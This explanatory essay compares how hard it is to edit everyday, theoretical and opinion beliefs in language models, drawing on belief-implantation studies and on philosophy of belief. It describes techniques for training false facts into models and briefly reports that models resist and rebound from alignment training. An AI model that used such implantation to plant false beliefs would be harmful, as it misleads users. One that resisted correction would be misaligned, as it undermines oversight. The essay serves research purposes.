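# Are everyday commonsense beliefs in language models harder to edit than theoretical ones?

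## What the question asks and how a model's beliefs are changed

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn several kinds of claims from very large amounts of text. Some are everyday beliefs, such as that an unsupported cup falls, which nearly everyone holds without being taught. Others are established theories, such as that gravity weakens with the square of distance. These are well-confirmed claims about things no one observes directly, and people learn them from teachers and books. Still others are contested opinions, such as that governments should ban single-use plastics, on which informed people disagree. People seem to give up doctrines and scientific theories more readily than everyday beliefs. The question is whether language models show the same pattern when someone tries to change their answers.

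In ordinary speech, "theoretical" covers both the law of gravity and the case against plastics, but a comparison should treat them separately. Physics textbooks agree on the exponent in the law of gravity, so a model trained on text repeatedly sees the same answer. People write on both sides of plastics and gun control, so the model has already seen the opposing case. The limited evidence suggests that the two kinds of belief behave differently. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, classed "gravity follows an inverse cube law" among the most blatant falsehoods they trained into models, and that group held up poorly under scrutiny. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found that Grok 4's stated positions shifted by 27.2% after it simply read opposing political texts. These results should not be compared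 directly, because training a model differs greatly from giving it texts to read. Still, an experimenter who averaged over "theories" could find them hard or easy to change depending on how many were about physics.

### What "belief" means for a model

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use a modest definition in which a model believes a fact if it behaves as though it does. A fuller definition considers the model's answers, how it applies the fact, and its internal states. Under this definition, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F gives that figure when asked, writes it into code for a smart oven, and has internal activity on the sentence that resembles its activity on true sentences. Belief depth is the extent to which an implanted claim passes tests like these.

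A model's answer is only a stated belief, and it can differ from the rest of the model's behavior. Geng and colleagues had pairs of models debate moral and safety questions, then looked at both their answers and the actions they chose. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and 40.6% of its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated beliefs and 40.0% of its actions.

Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that training rewards only the prediction of tokens (words or pieces of words), so any beliefs a model has are about correlations between tokens. On that view, a model could have beliefs about which words tend to follow "cup", but not about cups. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this kind of argument confuses what a system is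 for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. They would count an internal state as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent with the model's other such states, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's output. They leave open whether any model meets these criteria.

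Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set aside the metaphysics of belief and test whether the concept is useful. They asked models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they used some of the answers to infer a number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions put the answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. This is decent support for attributing beliefs to strong models, but little evidence of how firmly they hold them, since a sensible judge would be unsure about every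 case.

### Training, editing and persuasion

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining sets these weights by having the model predict the next token in a passage, then adjusting them slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After this is repeated over a large part of the internet, the model can write fluent text and answer many questions correctly. There are three ways to change its answers afterwards.

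Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of material. It can change a model's opinions as well as its factual beliefs. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their outlook shifted less on topics further from the training material. For factual claims, a common method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of machine-written articles, reports and textbook passages that take the claim for granted.

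Fine-tuning may adjust every weight, but a cheaper variant freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank adapter, a small correction added on top. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapted matrix is

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *r*, the rank, is small. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers to learn where the full matrix has almost 16.8 million. A small correction can still carry a belief. Slocum and colleagues usually used rank 64, but rank 1 also worked once they went through the documents ten times instead of once.

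Weight editing skips most of the training. The editor writes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object ("British Shorthair", "is a kind of", "cat") and calculates a change to chosen weights that will make the model produce a different object, such as "dog". Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats part of the network as a memory in which keys retrieve values. It solves a least-squares problem to insert a new pair while changing the other stored pairs as little as possible. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts at once.

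Persuading a model through the prompt does not change its weights. The user puts an argument, a document or a flat assertion into the conversation, and the model's later answers take account of it. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that a prompt has the same effect on the output as a certain change of weights would have, but the stored weights stay the same and the effect ends when the prompt is removed. Each new conversation starts from the same state, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. (Assistants with a memory feature are a partial exception, because they carry text over from one session to the next.) Even while the prompt is present, the model may not believe what it says. When Sutradhar and Roger placed a false fact in the prompt of an unmodified model, the model often answered as if the fact were true but nearly always named the prompt as its source, which looks more like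 compliance than belief.

### Prior plausibility

Whatever the route, one would expect a strange claim to go in less easily than a reasonable one. Prior plausibility puts a number on this. It is the probability that the model gives to the new claim, following a suitable prompt, before anyone tries to change anything:

prior plausibility = *p*(new claim | prompt)

implausibility = −log *p*(new claim | prompt)

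The logarithm turns tiny probabilities into manageable numbers. Suppose a model gives the word "rose" a probability of 0.0001 after "She let go of the cup and it", "cubed" 0.01 after "Gravity weakens with distance", and "legal" 0.3 after "Single-use plastics should be". With natural logarithms, the implausibilities are 9.2, 4.6 and 1.2. Each further tenfold drop in probability would add 2.3.

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, introduced this measure to weight editing, calling it "perplexingness". One of their examples is an edit that reclassifies cats from animals to plants. They scored the new claim because the probability of the old one had shown no significant relation to how well the edits worked. Their evidence suggests that an edit's success depends more on the new claim than on the belief it replaces.

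The measure depends on a claim's length and wording as well as its plausibility. Probabilities multiply along a sentence, so longer claims score lower, and comparisons need claims of similar length or a fixed set of options. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones, and found that they did better when the word that made the event possible was common or closely related to its context. Some of the 9.2 for the rising cup could reflect how often "rose" appears in text generally.

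A more serious limit is that plausibility differs from entrenchment, which is how strongly a belief resists change relative to the model's other beliefs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses expects heads next time with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses gives 0.5, and so do twenty heads in forty. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 0.6, but the second rises only to about 0.51.

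Language models are erratic on this point. Li and colleagues gave nine of them the results of 64 tosses and measured how many new tosses the resulting estimate was worth. The answer should have been 64, but it ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the tosses individually and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The prompt set up these beliefs, so the finding may not carry over to beliefs from pretraining. If it does, the form in which a claim appears in the training data could matter as much as the amount of evidence for it. Everyday beliefs and theories appear there in different forms, since people write down the inverse-square law but seldom write that cups fall.

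### What "harder to edit" can mean

The phrase has at least three senses, and experimenters do not all measure the same one.

A belief may be harder to edit because changing it takes more training. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models typically came to believe false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in the most blatantly false claims kept increasing with more documents.

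The change may instead be shallower. Their edited model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to criticise a text asserting the law, it could identify the law as false.

A belief may also be harder to edit in the sense that the change reverts sooner. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited 1,000 facts in the model Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated reasoning questions. The success rate of the edits fell from 93% to 50%, the largest drop of its kind in their main comparison. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that knowledge from pretraining survives fine-tuning better than edited knowledge does, perhaps because it appeared in many phrasings during training and is stored across many layers.

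Reversion is the hardest of these to interpret, because it depends on what the model is trained on afterwards. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught every fact by repeating a single statement, the model finally answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% when they used varied examples. A follow-up experiment traced the difference to how they taught the later facts. Using varied examples for those raised retention of an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while how they had taught the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost a fact. For facts taught by repetition on which the model failed every question at the end, it typically kept 69% of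 the increase in the statement's log-probability that training had produced.

Research on alignment hints that a model can be harder to change in one sense without being harder to change in another. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) treats a model's resistance to training in desired behaviour and its rebound afterwards as separate phenomena. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), summarising that work, notes that more deeply aligned models revert faster under opposing training. These findings concern behaviour rather than belief, but they give reason not to assume that a change which took more training will last longer.

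The following figures are invented. They describe one model and three false or reversed claims, each trained in until the model asserts it 80% of the time.

| New claim | Documents needed | Still asserted when challenged | Still asserted after unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped cups rise | 20,000 | 60% | 50% |
| Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | 8,000 | 25% | 65% |
| Governments should not ban single-use plastics | 1,000 | 55% | 20% |

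The everyday belief is the hardest to edit if difficulty is measured by the number of documents needed to change it, but the theory is the hardest if the new belief is tested under challenge, because its replacement fails first. The opinion takes the least training to reverse, though the reversal also wears off fastest.

### Three hypotheses

The first possibility is that models have distinct strata. A stratum is a class of beliefs that, as a class, resists change more than the plausibility of each belief would predict. The anthropologist Robin Horton's division between everyday causal thinking and theories of hidden entities suggests something like this for people. The philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of belief as a web with a sheltered centre has no sharp layers, so it fits better with resistance that varies by degree.

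Everyday beliefs might be harder to edit on average only because their denials are so implausible, not because they belong to a separate layer. Difficulty would then rise smoothly with the implausibility of the denial, and a theory whose denial was equally implausible would be just as hard to edit. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence for this. Across 24 false facts, the probability a model gave to the false option before editing accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well the edit worked, on most of their measures. The remaining 40% could reflect a difference between kinds of belief, or it could be noise.

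The third hypothesis is that the difficulty of editing has no consistent ordering by kind of belief. Either everyday beliefs are harder to edit with one method and easier with another, or the classes do not differ. One small study is a reason to be cautious about expecting neat results. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports training two Llama models on three false facts and tracking how they rated related statements, such as that schools would update their curricula after the discovery of a new dwarf planet. Statements that the models had rated as nearly certain or nearly impossible moved more than those in the middle. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a probability of 0.02 has almost no room to fall, although unrelated statements showed no such trend. The result also concerns statements related to the implanted claims, so it does not overturn the finding about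 the claims themselves.

Everyday beliefs may be harder to edit because of the kind of belief they are, or only because their denials are more implausible. To tell which, an experimenter would have to use one editing method on everyday beliefs, theories and opinions whose denials are equally implausible to the model. No published study appears to have done this. Matching them is difficult because hardly any political opinion has a denial as implausible as a cup rising when someone lets go of it. A fair comparison would probably use everyday beliefs whose denials are odd but not absurd, such as the belief that people who skip breakfast are hungry by noon.

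## Theories that divide everyday from theoretical belief

Theories of human belief differ on which beliefs should be hardest to change, and some do not separate everyday beliefs from theoretical ones. Robin Horton, who did fieldwork among the Kalabari people of the Niger Delta, drew that distinction most clearly. He wanted to explain why people blame illnesses on angry ancestors even though they fish, farm and trade much as anyone else does.

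### Horton's primary and secondary theory

Horton (1967), in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, argued that people use spirits in traditional African thought much as scientists use atoms, to explain what common sense cannot. When a sickness persists for no visible reason, the patient's relatives call a diviner. The diviner may trace it to an ancestor angered by the patient's bad behaviour towards kin, and prescribe offerings and a reconciliation. A doctor who blames bacteria also links something visible to something hidden. In the paper's first part, Horton complained that anthropologists had missed the resemblance because some knew too little about the theories of their own culture and others mistook an unfamiliar idiom for an absence of theory.

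In 1967 Robin Horton called the two levels common sense and theory. He renamed them primary and secondary theory in a 1982 essay, *Tradition and Modernity Revisited*. Smith (1995) quotes his definition of primary theory at length in *Formal Ontology, Common Sense and Cognitive Science*. Primary theory describes a world of solid, lasting objects, from about a hundred times smaller than a person to a hundred times larger. One object changes another by pushing or pulling it, so causes must be close to their effects in space and time. Objects are left or right of each other, above or below, in front or behind, inside or outside, and touching or separate. Events come before, after or at the same time as other events. Primary theory also distinguishes people from everything else, and oneself from other people.

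Horton accepted that some communities may develop parts of this picture in more detail than others, but he thought the framework was the same everywhere. Secondary theory concerns what lies behind the visible world, and he found that it differs in kind between communities. For example, a Western anthropologist brought up on mechanical explanations may find a world run by spirits deeply alien.

Horton gave the example of African merchants, who often learned the languages of foreign trading partners without coming to doubt their own view of the world. He suggested that they dealt with their partners only at the level of common sense, where the words of one language have ready equivalents in the other. The anthropologist John Beattie had objected that anyone who learns a second language must discover other ways of dividing up the world. Horton replied that this happens only to people who also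 learn the other community's theories.

He explained the uniformity of primary theory in two ways. Solid objects behave the same way in Lagos and London, so everyone meets the same evidence. He also thought that natural selection had fitted the human brain to this way of thinking, which suits a species that lives by using its hands and cooperating. Smith similarly argues that some of these capacities must be inborn because learning already requires them. A child who could not tell shapes apart or notice similarities could not start learning.

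Secondary theory depends on primary theory in at least two ways. People build it by analogy with familiar things, so that spirits bear grudges as neighbours do, and atoms in a school model are little balls joined by rods. They also need familiar things to test it. As Smith points out, drawing on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, a particle physicist relies on dials, levers and test tubes, and would have no evidence if ordinary beliefs about such things were mostly false. Using physics to reject common sense as a whole would therefore be self-defeating. Science can still overturn individual everyday beliefs, as when astronomers used ordinary instruments to show that the earth moves, although it seems to stand still.

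### Objections to Horton

Most of the critics attacked Horton's account of religion but did not dispute primary theory. In the 1982 essay, Horton called some of them Symbolists, who treat religious thought as a kind of poetry, and others Fideists, who treat it as communion with spiritual beings. In *Horton Revisited*, Keita (2007) is sympathetic to both groups. He grants that magic and alchemy aimed to explain, predict and control events, and that science grew out of them, but he thinks religion mainly maintains a relationship with ancestors and gods. This would explain why many Africans have turned from traditional cures to modern medicine without losing their religious beliefs.

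Horton replied that the rival readings had little value as interpretation and survived because they spared traditional religion an unflattering comparison with science. But he accepted that people seek communion as well as practical results in religion, which he defined as an extension of social relationships beyond human society. He expected the practical side to fade as science advanced.

Another of Keita's objections matters more for resistance. Scientists are supposed to specify what result would count against a theory of genes or electrons, while believers in ancestral spirits have no such obligation. If both theories are "secondary", the term covers both regularly tested and untested beliefs, and there is little reason to expect these to be equally firm. Keita adds that religious practice often marks group membership, so a doubter may conform in public to avoid becoming an outsider.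 An observer who relied on what people professed would then overestimate how firmly they believed it.

Horton argued in 1967 that scientists may test their theories, but the Western public rarely does. In his view, most people accept atoms on the authority of scientists, much as a young villager accepts spirits on the authority of elders.

Horton and Keita also disagree about why theories diverge. In the 1982 essay, Horton held that people everywhere share the same basic rationality, and that differences in technology, economy and society lead them to use it differently. Keita finds this inconsistent, because if the same standards of reasoning apply everywhere, the evidence should favor some explanations over others wherever people live.

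Horton's division gives no clear prediction for contested opinions because they fit it badly. Marxism might count as secondary theory, since it posits hidden historical forces. But the opinion that governments should ban single-use plastics posits nothing hidden and is hardly common sense either.

### Why variation is a poor guide to resistance

Horton's main claim is about how much beliefs vary between cultures. This does not imply that the beliefs that vary least are the hardest to change, and his own examples include theories that vary widely but hardly change.

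When a diviner's remedy fails, the patient usually concludes that the diviner was a fraud or incompetent and finds another. The second diviner blames a different spirit, and may add that it had been hiding behind the first. The patient may do this until death without doubting that spirits cause illness. Anthropologists call such excuses "secondary elaboration". Horton thought they worked because the theory allowed several causes for the same illness. Kalabari diviners could blame heroes, ancestors, water-spirits or medicine-spirits, so a failed remedy meant only that they had picked the wrong one. A theory that allowed a single cause for each illness would have been much easier to refute.

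Scientists make excuses too, and may blame a failed prediction on dirty apparatus. But according to Horton, they keep count of the failures and eventually reject the theory. He attributed this to their knowledge that other theories are possible. People who know of only one theory fear chaos when it is threatened. When a missionary told an Ijo man to throw away his old gods, the man asked whether God really wanted him to climb a tall palm tree and let go. Emotional attachments make such a theory even harder to give up, because its spirits also provide company and inspire songs, dances and sculpture.

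Writing weakens a theory's hold on people by preserving what earlier generations believed, so readers can see that the theory has changed. Living in a trading city among people with other theories also weakens it. Horton originally described this as a contrast between "closed" and "open" societies. In 1982 he softened the contrast and paid more attention to whether a society's thinkers share one framework or argue for competing ones.

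A belief that is uniform across cultures may still be easy to change. If people believe that unsupported things fall only because they have watched it happen, a helium balloon is enough to teach them an exception. Beliefs that are uniform because of the structure of the brain should be harder to change. Psychologists cannot tell these two cases apart by comparing cultures, which is one reason they have turned to experiments on infants and adults.

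### Sperber's intuitive and reflective beliefs

Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, made a similar distinction in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997), but he classified beliefs by how people hold them. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and automatic inference. Someone who sees a cup fall off a table believes that it fell, without needing to consider why that belief is justified. A reflective belief depends on a further belief about it, for example that it came from a teacher who knows physics. This lets people accept things they only half understand, as when a student believes that space is curved but cannot say quite what that means.

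Sperber, like Horton, thought that people hold their common-sense picture of the world rather rigidly. He thought that reflective beliefs vary in strength, from passing opinions to religious creeds, but each is only as secure as whatever supports it. For example, a student who discovers that their physics textbook was a hoax has less reason to believe in curved space, but no new reason to doubt that cups fall.

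This has an advantage over Horton's scheme because it accommodates contested opinions. People can usually give a reason for wanting to ban plastics, or name someone they trust who wants to. It also suggests that an opponent who cannot refute a theory may still be able to change the belief by discrediting its source, whereas an everyday belief often has no source to discredit.

### Quine's web

Quine rejected any sharp boundary of this kind. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he compared a person's beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an observation conflicts with those beliefs, some belief has to change, but there is always a choice about which. Someone who sees a cup hanging in mid-air could conclude that a thread is holding it, that they are hallucinating, that cups do not always fall, that physicists are wrong about gravity or, at the extreme, that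 a contradiction can be true. Quine thought that people prefer the change that least disturbs the rest of their beliefs, which here probably means looking for a thread.

On this picture, a belief is secure to the extent that other beliefs depend on it. Quine put statements such as "there are brick houses on Elm Street" near the edge, and logic, mathematics and the most general parts of physics near the centre. Even logic is open to revision. He mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of the excluded middle (either a statement or its negation is true). Beliefs about ordinary objects are not exempt either. He regarded physical objects and Homer's gods as posits that differ only in degree, although physical objects have been far more useful for making sense of experience.

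Evans-Pritchard had used a similar image in the 1930s for the beliefs of the Azande of central Africa. In a passage Horton quotes, he describes witchcraft, oracles and witch-doctors as strands of a "web of belief", so that a Zande who lost faith in one would have to give up the others. On this account, Zande beliefs are firm because they are connected, an explanation that would apply just as well to beliefs about visible things.

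Quine and Horton agree that some commonsense beliefs are firm, such as the belief in lasting, solid objects. Someone who gave it up would have to rethink almost everything, so it belongs near the centre of Quine's web. They disagree about whether isolated everyday beliefs are firmer than well-connected theories. Very little depends on the belief that honey sticks to the fingers, while a great deal of physics and chemistry depends on the conservation of energy. On Horton's and Sperber's accounts, the belief about honey should be firmer. On Quine's, which Kim and Thorne have since tested on language models, a person who knows some science should give up the belief about honey first.

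### Entrenchment as an ordering

Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave the notion of firmer and weaker beliefs a precise form in *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (1988). They wrote *A* ≤ *B* to mean that *B* is at least as entrenched as *A*, and proposed five conditions:

- If *A* ≤ *B* and *B* ≤ *C*, then *A* ≤ *C*.
- If *A* logically entails *B*, then *A* ≤ *B*.
- Either *A* ≤ (*A* and *B*) or *B* ≤ (*A* and *B*).
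- As long as a person's beliefs are consistent, the claims at the very bottom are exactly those the person does not believe.
- Only logical truths are at the very top.

The second condition holds because anyone who gives up *B* must also give up any *A* that entails it, so *A* cannot be more entrenched than *B*. Together, the second and third conditions make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weaker part. By contrast, a conjunction can be less probable than either of its parts. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, their conjunction has a probability of 0.81.

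The ordering determines what happens in a contraction, which removes a belief without putting its denial in its place. To remove *A*, where *A* is not a logical truth, a person keeps another belief *B* only if

*A* < (*A* or *B*)

"*A* or *B*" means that if *A* is false, *B* still holds. Under the rule, the person keeps *B* if they believe "*A* or *B*" more firmly than *A*.

Return to the hanging cup, and suppose that the observer began with three beliefs:

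- *S*: nothing supports this cup.
- *R*: if nothing supports this cup, it falls.
- *F*: this cup falls.

*S* and *R* together entail *F*. Having seen the cup hang there, the observer has to give up *F*, and so cannot keep both *S* and *R*. Let the ordering be

*F* = *S* = (*F* or *S*) < *R*

where the equals sign means "equally entrenched". To decide about *R*, the observer compares *F* with "*F* or *R*". Since *F* entails *R*, "*F* or *R*" is equivalent to *R*, which ranks above *F*, so *R* stays. To decide about *S*, the observer compares *F* with "*F* or *S*". These are level, so *S* goes. The observer still believes that the cup would fall without support, but no longer believes that it is unsupported.

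The result depends on the ordering. Suppose the observer has already passed a hand all around the cup and found nothing. Now *S* may be secure and *R* the weaker belief:

*F* = *R* < *S* = (*F* or *S*)

Under the same rule, the observer now keeps *S* and removes *R*, and so no longer expects this cup to fall when nothing supports it.

In discussing what determines how beliefs rank, Gärdenfors emphasised how useful they are in inquiry and planning. For example, chemists would have to rethink much more if they changed their minds about the combining weights of two substances than about how the substances taste. This is closer to Quine than to Horton, since combining weights are theoretical and tastes are everyday. Gärdenfors and Makinson did not claim that everyday beliefs always rank above theories.

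The conditions on entrenchment do give some everyday beliefs an advantage. Newton's law of gravity, together with assumptions about the cup and its surroundings, entails that a dropped cup falls. The belief that it falls must then be at least as entrenched as the least entrenched of these premises. If the assumptions are at least as entrenched as the law, so is the everyday belief. When physicists replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's, nobody began to doubt that cups fall. An everyday belief can therefore outlast the theory that explains it without belonging to a special layer of beliefs. This argument does not help to compare the belief that cups fall with a belief about a plastics ban, because neither entails the other. It also assumes an ideal reasoner who draws every logical consequence, which no person or language model does.

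### Churchland on folk psychology

Horton put people and objects together in primary theory. Paul Churchland, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), argued that the everyday understanding of people, which philosophers call folk psychology, is a theory that science might replace. Folk psychology explains what people do by their beliefs, desires and fears. It relies on rough laws, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, unless they want something else more.

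Churchland thought this theory was probably false. It explains little about sleep, mental illness or memory. It has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, except that people have stopped using it to explain storms and the sea. It also fits poorly with what scientists have learned about the brain. He expected neuroscience to displace it much as chemistry displaced alchemy.

Churchland's argument exposes a difficulty in Horton's division, because everyday folk psychology also posits things people cannot see, such as desires. Horton could reply that all human communities seem to explain behaviour this way, whereas only some appeal to witchcraft or electrons. Folk psychology's long history, which Churchland counted as stagnation, would then be evidence that it belongs to primary theory. Smith instead argues that people have held some false beliefs about the mind, just as they misjudge the swing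 of a pendulum, but that their other beliefs about it may still contain a core of truth worth keeping.

Churchland's claim was mainly about what people should believe if neuroscience gave them something better than folk psychology. Folk psychology could be replaceable in this sense and still be hard to give up.

### What each account predicts

These writers had human believers in mind, and not all of their reasons apply to language models. If everyday beliefs are firm because of an inherited brain structure, there is no reason to expect them to be firm in a model, which doesn't inherit one. But they might be firm in a model too if the cause is that the evidence for them is the same everywhere, since writers in every culture take for granted that cups are solid and people have motives.

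Horton's point about writing applies more directly. The books and articles used to train models describe the ether, phlogiston and the earth-centred universe along with the theories that replaced them. A model trained on them has been exposed to far more alternative theories than a member of a closed society could be. One would then expect it to accept the ether, which many physicists once believed in, more readily than the inverse-cube law that Slocum and colleagues used, which few people have ever believed. But the ether is probably also more plausible to a model, and that could produce the same result.

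Sperber's distinction is harder to apply, because everything a model learns from text is someone's testimony, so its beliefs could all count as reflective. But writers often credit the law of gravity to Newton and seldom credit anyone with discovering that cups fall. If this difference affects what a model learns, a report that physicists had withdrawn a result should change its theoretical beliefs more than its everyday ones.

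The accounts lead to the following expectations for people, models or any other system of beliefs. The entries for Churchland and for Gärdenfors and Makinson assume a fairly rational believer.

| Account | Beliefs that should resist change most | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Horton, if primary theory is firm as well as uniform | Everyday beliefs about objects and people | Theories with equally implausible denials prove just as hard to change |
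| Sperber | Beliefs that do not depend on a source or an argument | Discrediting experts weakens everyday beliefs as much as theories |
| Quine | Beliefs on which many others depend, including logic and general theory | Isolated everyday beliefs prove firmer than well-connected theories |
| Gärdenfors and Makinson | No particular kind, but a consequence is at least as firm as any belief that entails it | The believer drops a consequence and keeps the belief that entails it |
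| Churchland | Theories with no better rival, with no exemption for folk psychology | Folk psychology survives after the believer has learned a more successful theory of behaviour |

The belief that dropped cups fall is a poor test of these accounts because Horton's, Sperber's and Quine's would all lead us to expect it to be firm. Comparing a belief about honey with belief in the conservation of energy would be a better test, provided the believer found their denials equally implausible. To test Gärdenfors and Makinson's conditions, one could train a model to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity and ask it what happens to a dropped cup. The cup would still fall under that law, so a model that accepted the law but expected the cup to rise would be rejecting one of the law's plainest consequences.

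## How firmly people hold intuitive physics and folk psychology

If natural selection shaped everyday thinking about objects and people, as Horton believed, some of that thinking should appear in babies before anyone teaches it to them. Psychologists have looked for it in babies, and have also tested whether people still think this way after a scientific education.

### Core knowledge in infants

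Elizabeth Spelke argues that children are born with a few specialised systems for understanding the world, which she calls core knowledge. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, listed four, for objects, actions, number and space, and suggested a fifth for social partners. Spelke, in *Precis of What Babies Know*, now counts at least six. On this account, infants treat objects as solid bodies that hold together, continue to exist when hidden and move when something touches them. They treat people and animals as agents with goals. However, young infants have no consistent expectations about shadows or piles of sand (Spelke, 2013).

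Spelke also describes these systems as encapsulated, which means that a person's other knowledge has little effect on how they work. The usual comparison is with optical illusions, where someone who has measured two lines and found them equal may still see one as longer. If core knowledge works like this, a textbook could change what people say about objects without changing how they expect objects to behave.

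Susan Carey, another developmental psychologist, agrees that infants have such systems but has paid more attention to the intuitive theories children build on them, such as the theory that heat is a substance that flows in and out of things. Children later have to replace these theories with scientific ones, a process Carey calls conceptual change. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, Carey (2000) concluded that the average student does not finish this process until well into the second decade of life. An everyday belief may therefore come from core knowledge or from an intuitive theory, and Carey expects teaching to change only the theories.

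Most of the evidence about infants comes from how long they look at things. In a 1992 experiment cited by Spelke (2000), Karen Wynn sat five-month-olds in front of a small stage, where a hand put down a doll and a screen came up to hide it. The hand then carried a second doll behind the screen and came out empty. When the screen dropped, the babies saw either two dolls or, if an experimenter had secretly removed one, a single doll. They looked longer at the single doll, and Wynn concluded that they had expected two.

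Amanda Woodward used a similar method in 1998 to study expectations about agents. Nine-month-olds watched an arm reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys. Sometimes the arm reached to the same side and grasped the new toy, and sometimes it reached to the other side for the old one. The babies looked longer when the arm went for the new toy, even though the movement was familiar. They seem to have paid more attention to what the person wanted than to where the arm went. Babies did not show this pattern when a rod touched the toy instead of a hand.

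The belief that unsupported things fall may not be core knowledge. In experiments that Spelke and her colleagues published in 1992, four-month-olds looked longer when a falling ball seemed to have passed through a solid surface, but not when it seemed to have stopped in mid-air. Babies apparently learn about support over the following months. If so, the belief that a dropped cup falls is a worse example of an inborn belief than the belief that a cup is solid.

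### Doubts about looking time

A baby who looks longer at one display than another has noticed a difference between them, but may not have expected anything. In Wynn's addition test, the stage held one doll at the start, and the impossible result was also one doll. In her subtraction test, both numbers were two. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks pointed out in 2002 that babies who preferred a familiar display would look longer at the impossible result in both tests. Familiarity does not explain why Wynn's babies also looked longer at three dolls than at two after seeing one added to one, so Cohen and Marks proposed that babies also like to look at more things. Their explanation is less elegant because it uses two preferences instead of one expectation, but it doesn't require babies to do arithmetic.

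Some laboratories failed to reproduce Wynn's result. In 2017, Christodoulou, Lac and Moore combined 26 samples totalling 550 infants and found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations in the direction she reported. They thought journals had probably favoured positive results to some extent, but that the effect would remain after correcting for this. The effect is therefore probably real but small, and its cause is still disputed.

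A well-known finding about how infants judge agents has replicated less well. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants who had watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down mostly reached for the helper. In 2024, the ManyBabies consortium published a repeat of the test in 37 laboratories with about a thousand infants. About 49% of the infants who saw the helping and hindering chose the helper, as expected if they chose at random. This is a reason to be careful about small infant studies that nobody has repeated on this scale. It does not undermine Woodward's experiment, because a baby could understand what someone wants without preferring helpful people.

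Others accept the results but doubt that the knowledge is innate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* treats rational constructivism as a rival to core cognition. Rational constructivists think that infants begin with less and learn much of the rest statistically from what they see. The difference matters for language models because they are very good at statistical learning.

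### Whether science replaces intuition

In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) studied what happens to an intuitive theory once a person has learned the scientific one. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 short statements true or false as quickly as they could. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as "rocks are composed of matter", and disagree on the other half, such as "air is composed of matter", which is true although air seems like empty space. The students got about 84% of the first kind right and 63% of the second. They took an average of 3.3 seconds to judge the first kind and 0.44 seconds longer for the second.

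The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The students scored 47% and 50% on the counterintuitive statements about evolution and mechanics, which is about chance. Many of them had probably never learned the science properly, so their errors may not show that intuitions survive learning it. The delays are better evidence, because they remained in nine of the ten subject areas when the researchers counted only correct answers.

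Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger study, with 150 students, in 2012. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* reports that the counterintuitive statements again took almost half a second longer. Of the 50 concepts studied, 86% showed signs of conflict between science and intuition. The students who knew the most science were especially slow on the counterintuitive statements. If the delay arose because students had learned the counterintuitive facts less well and took longer to recall them, those students should have had the shortest delays.

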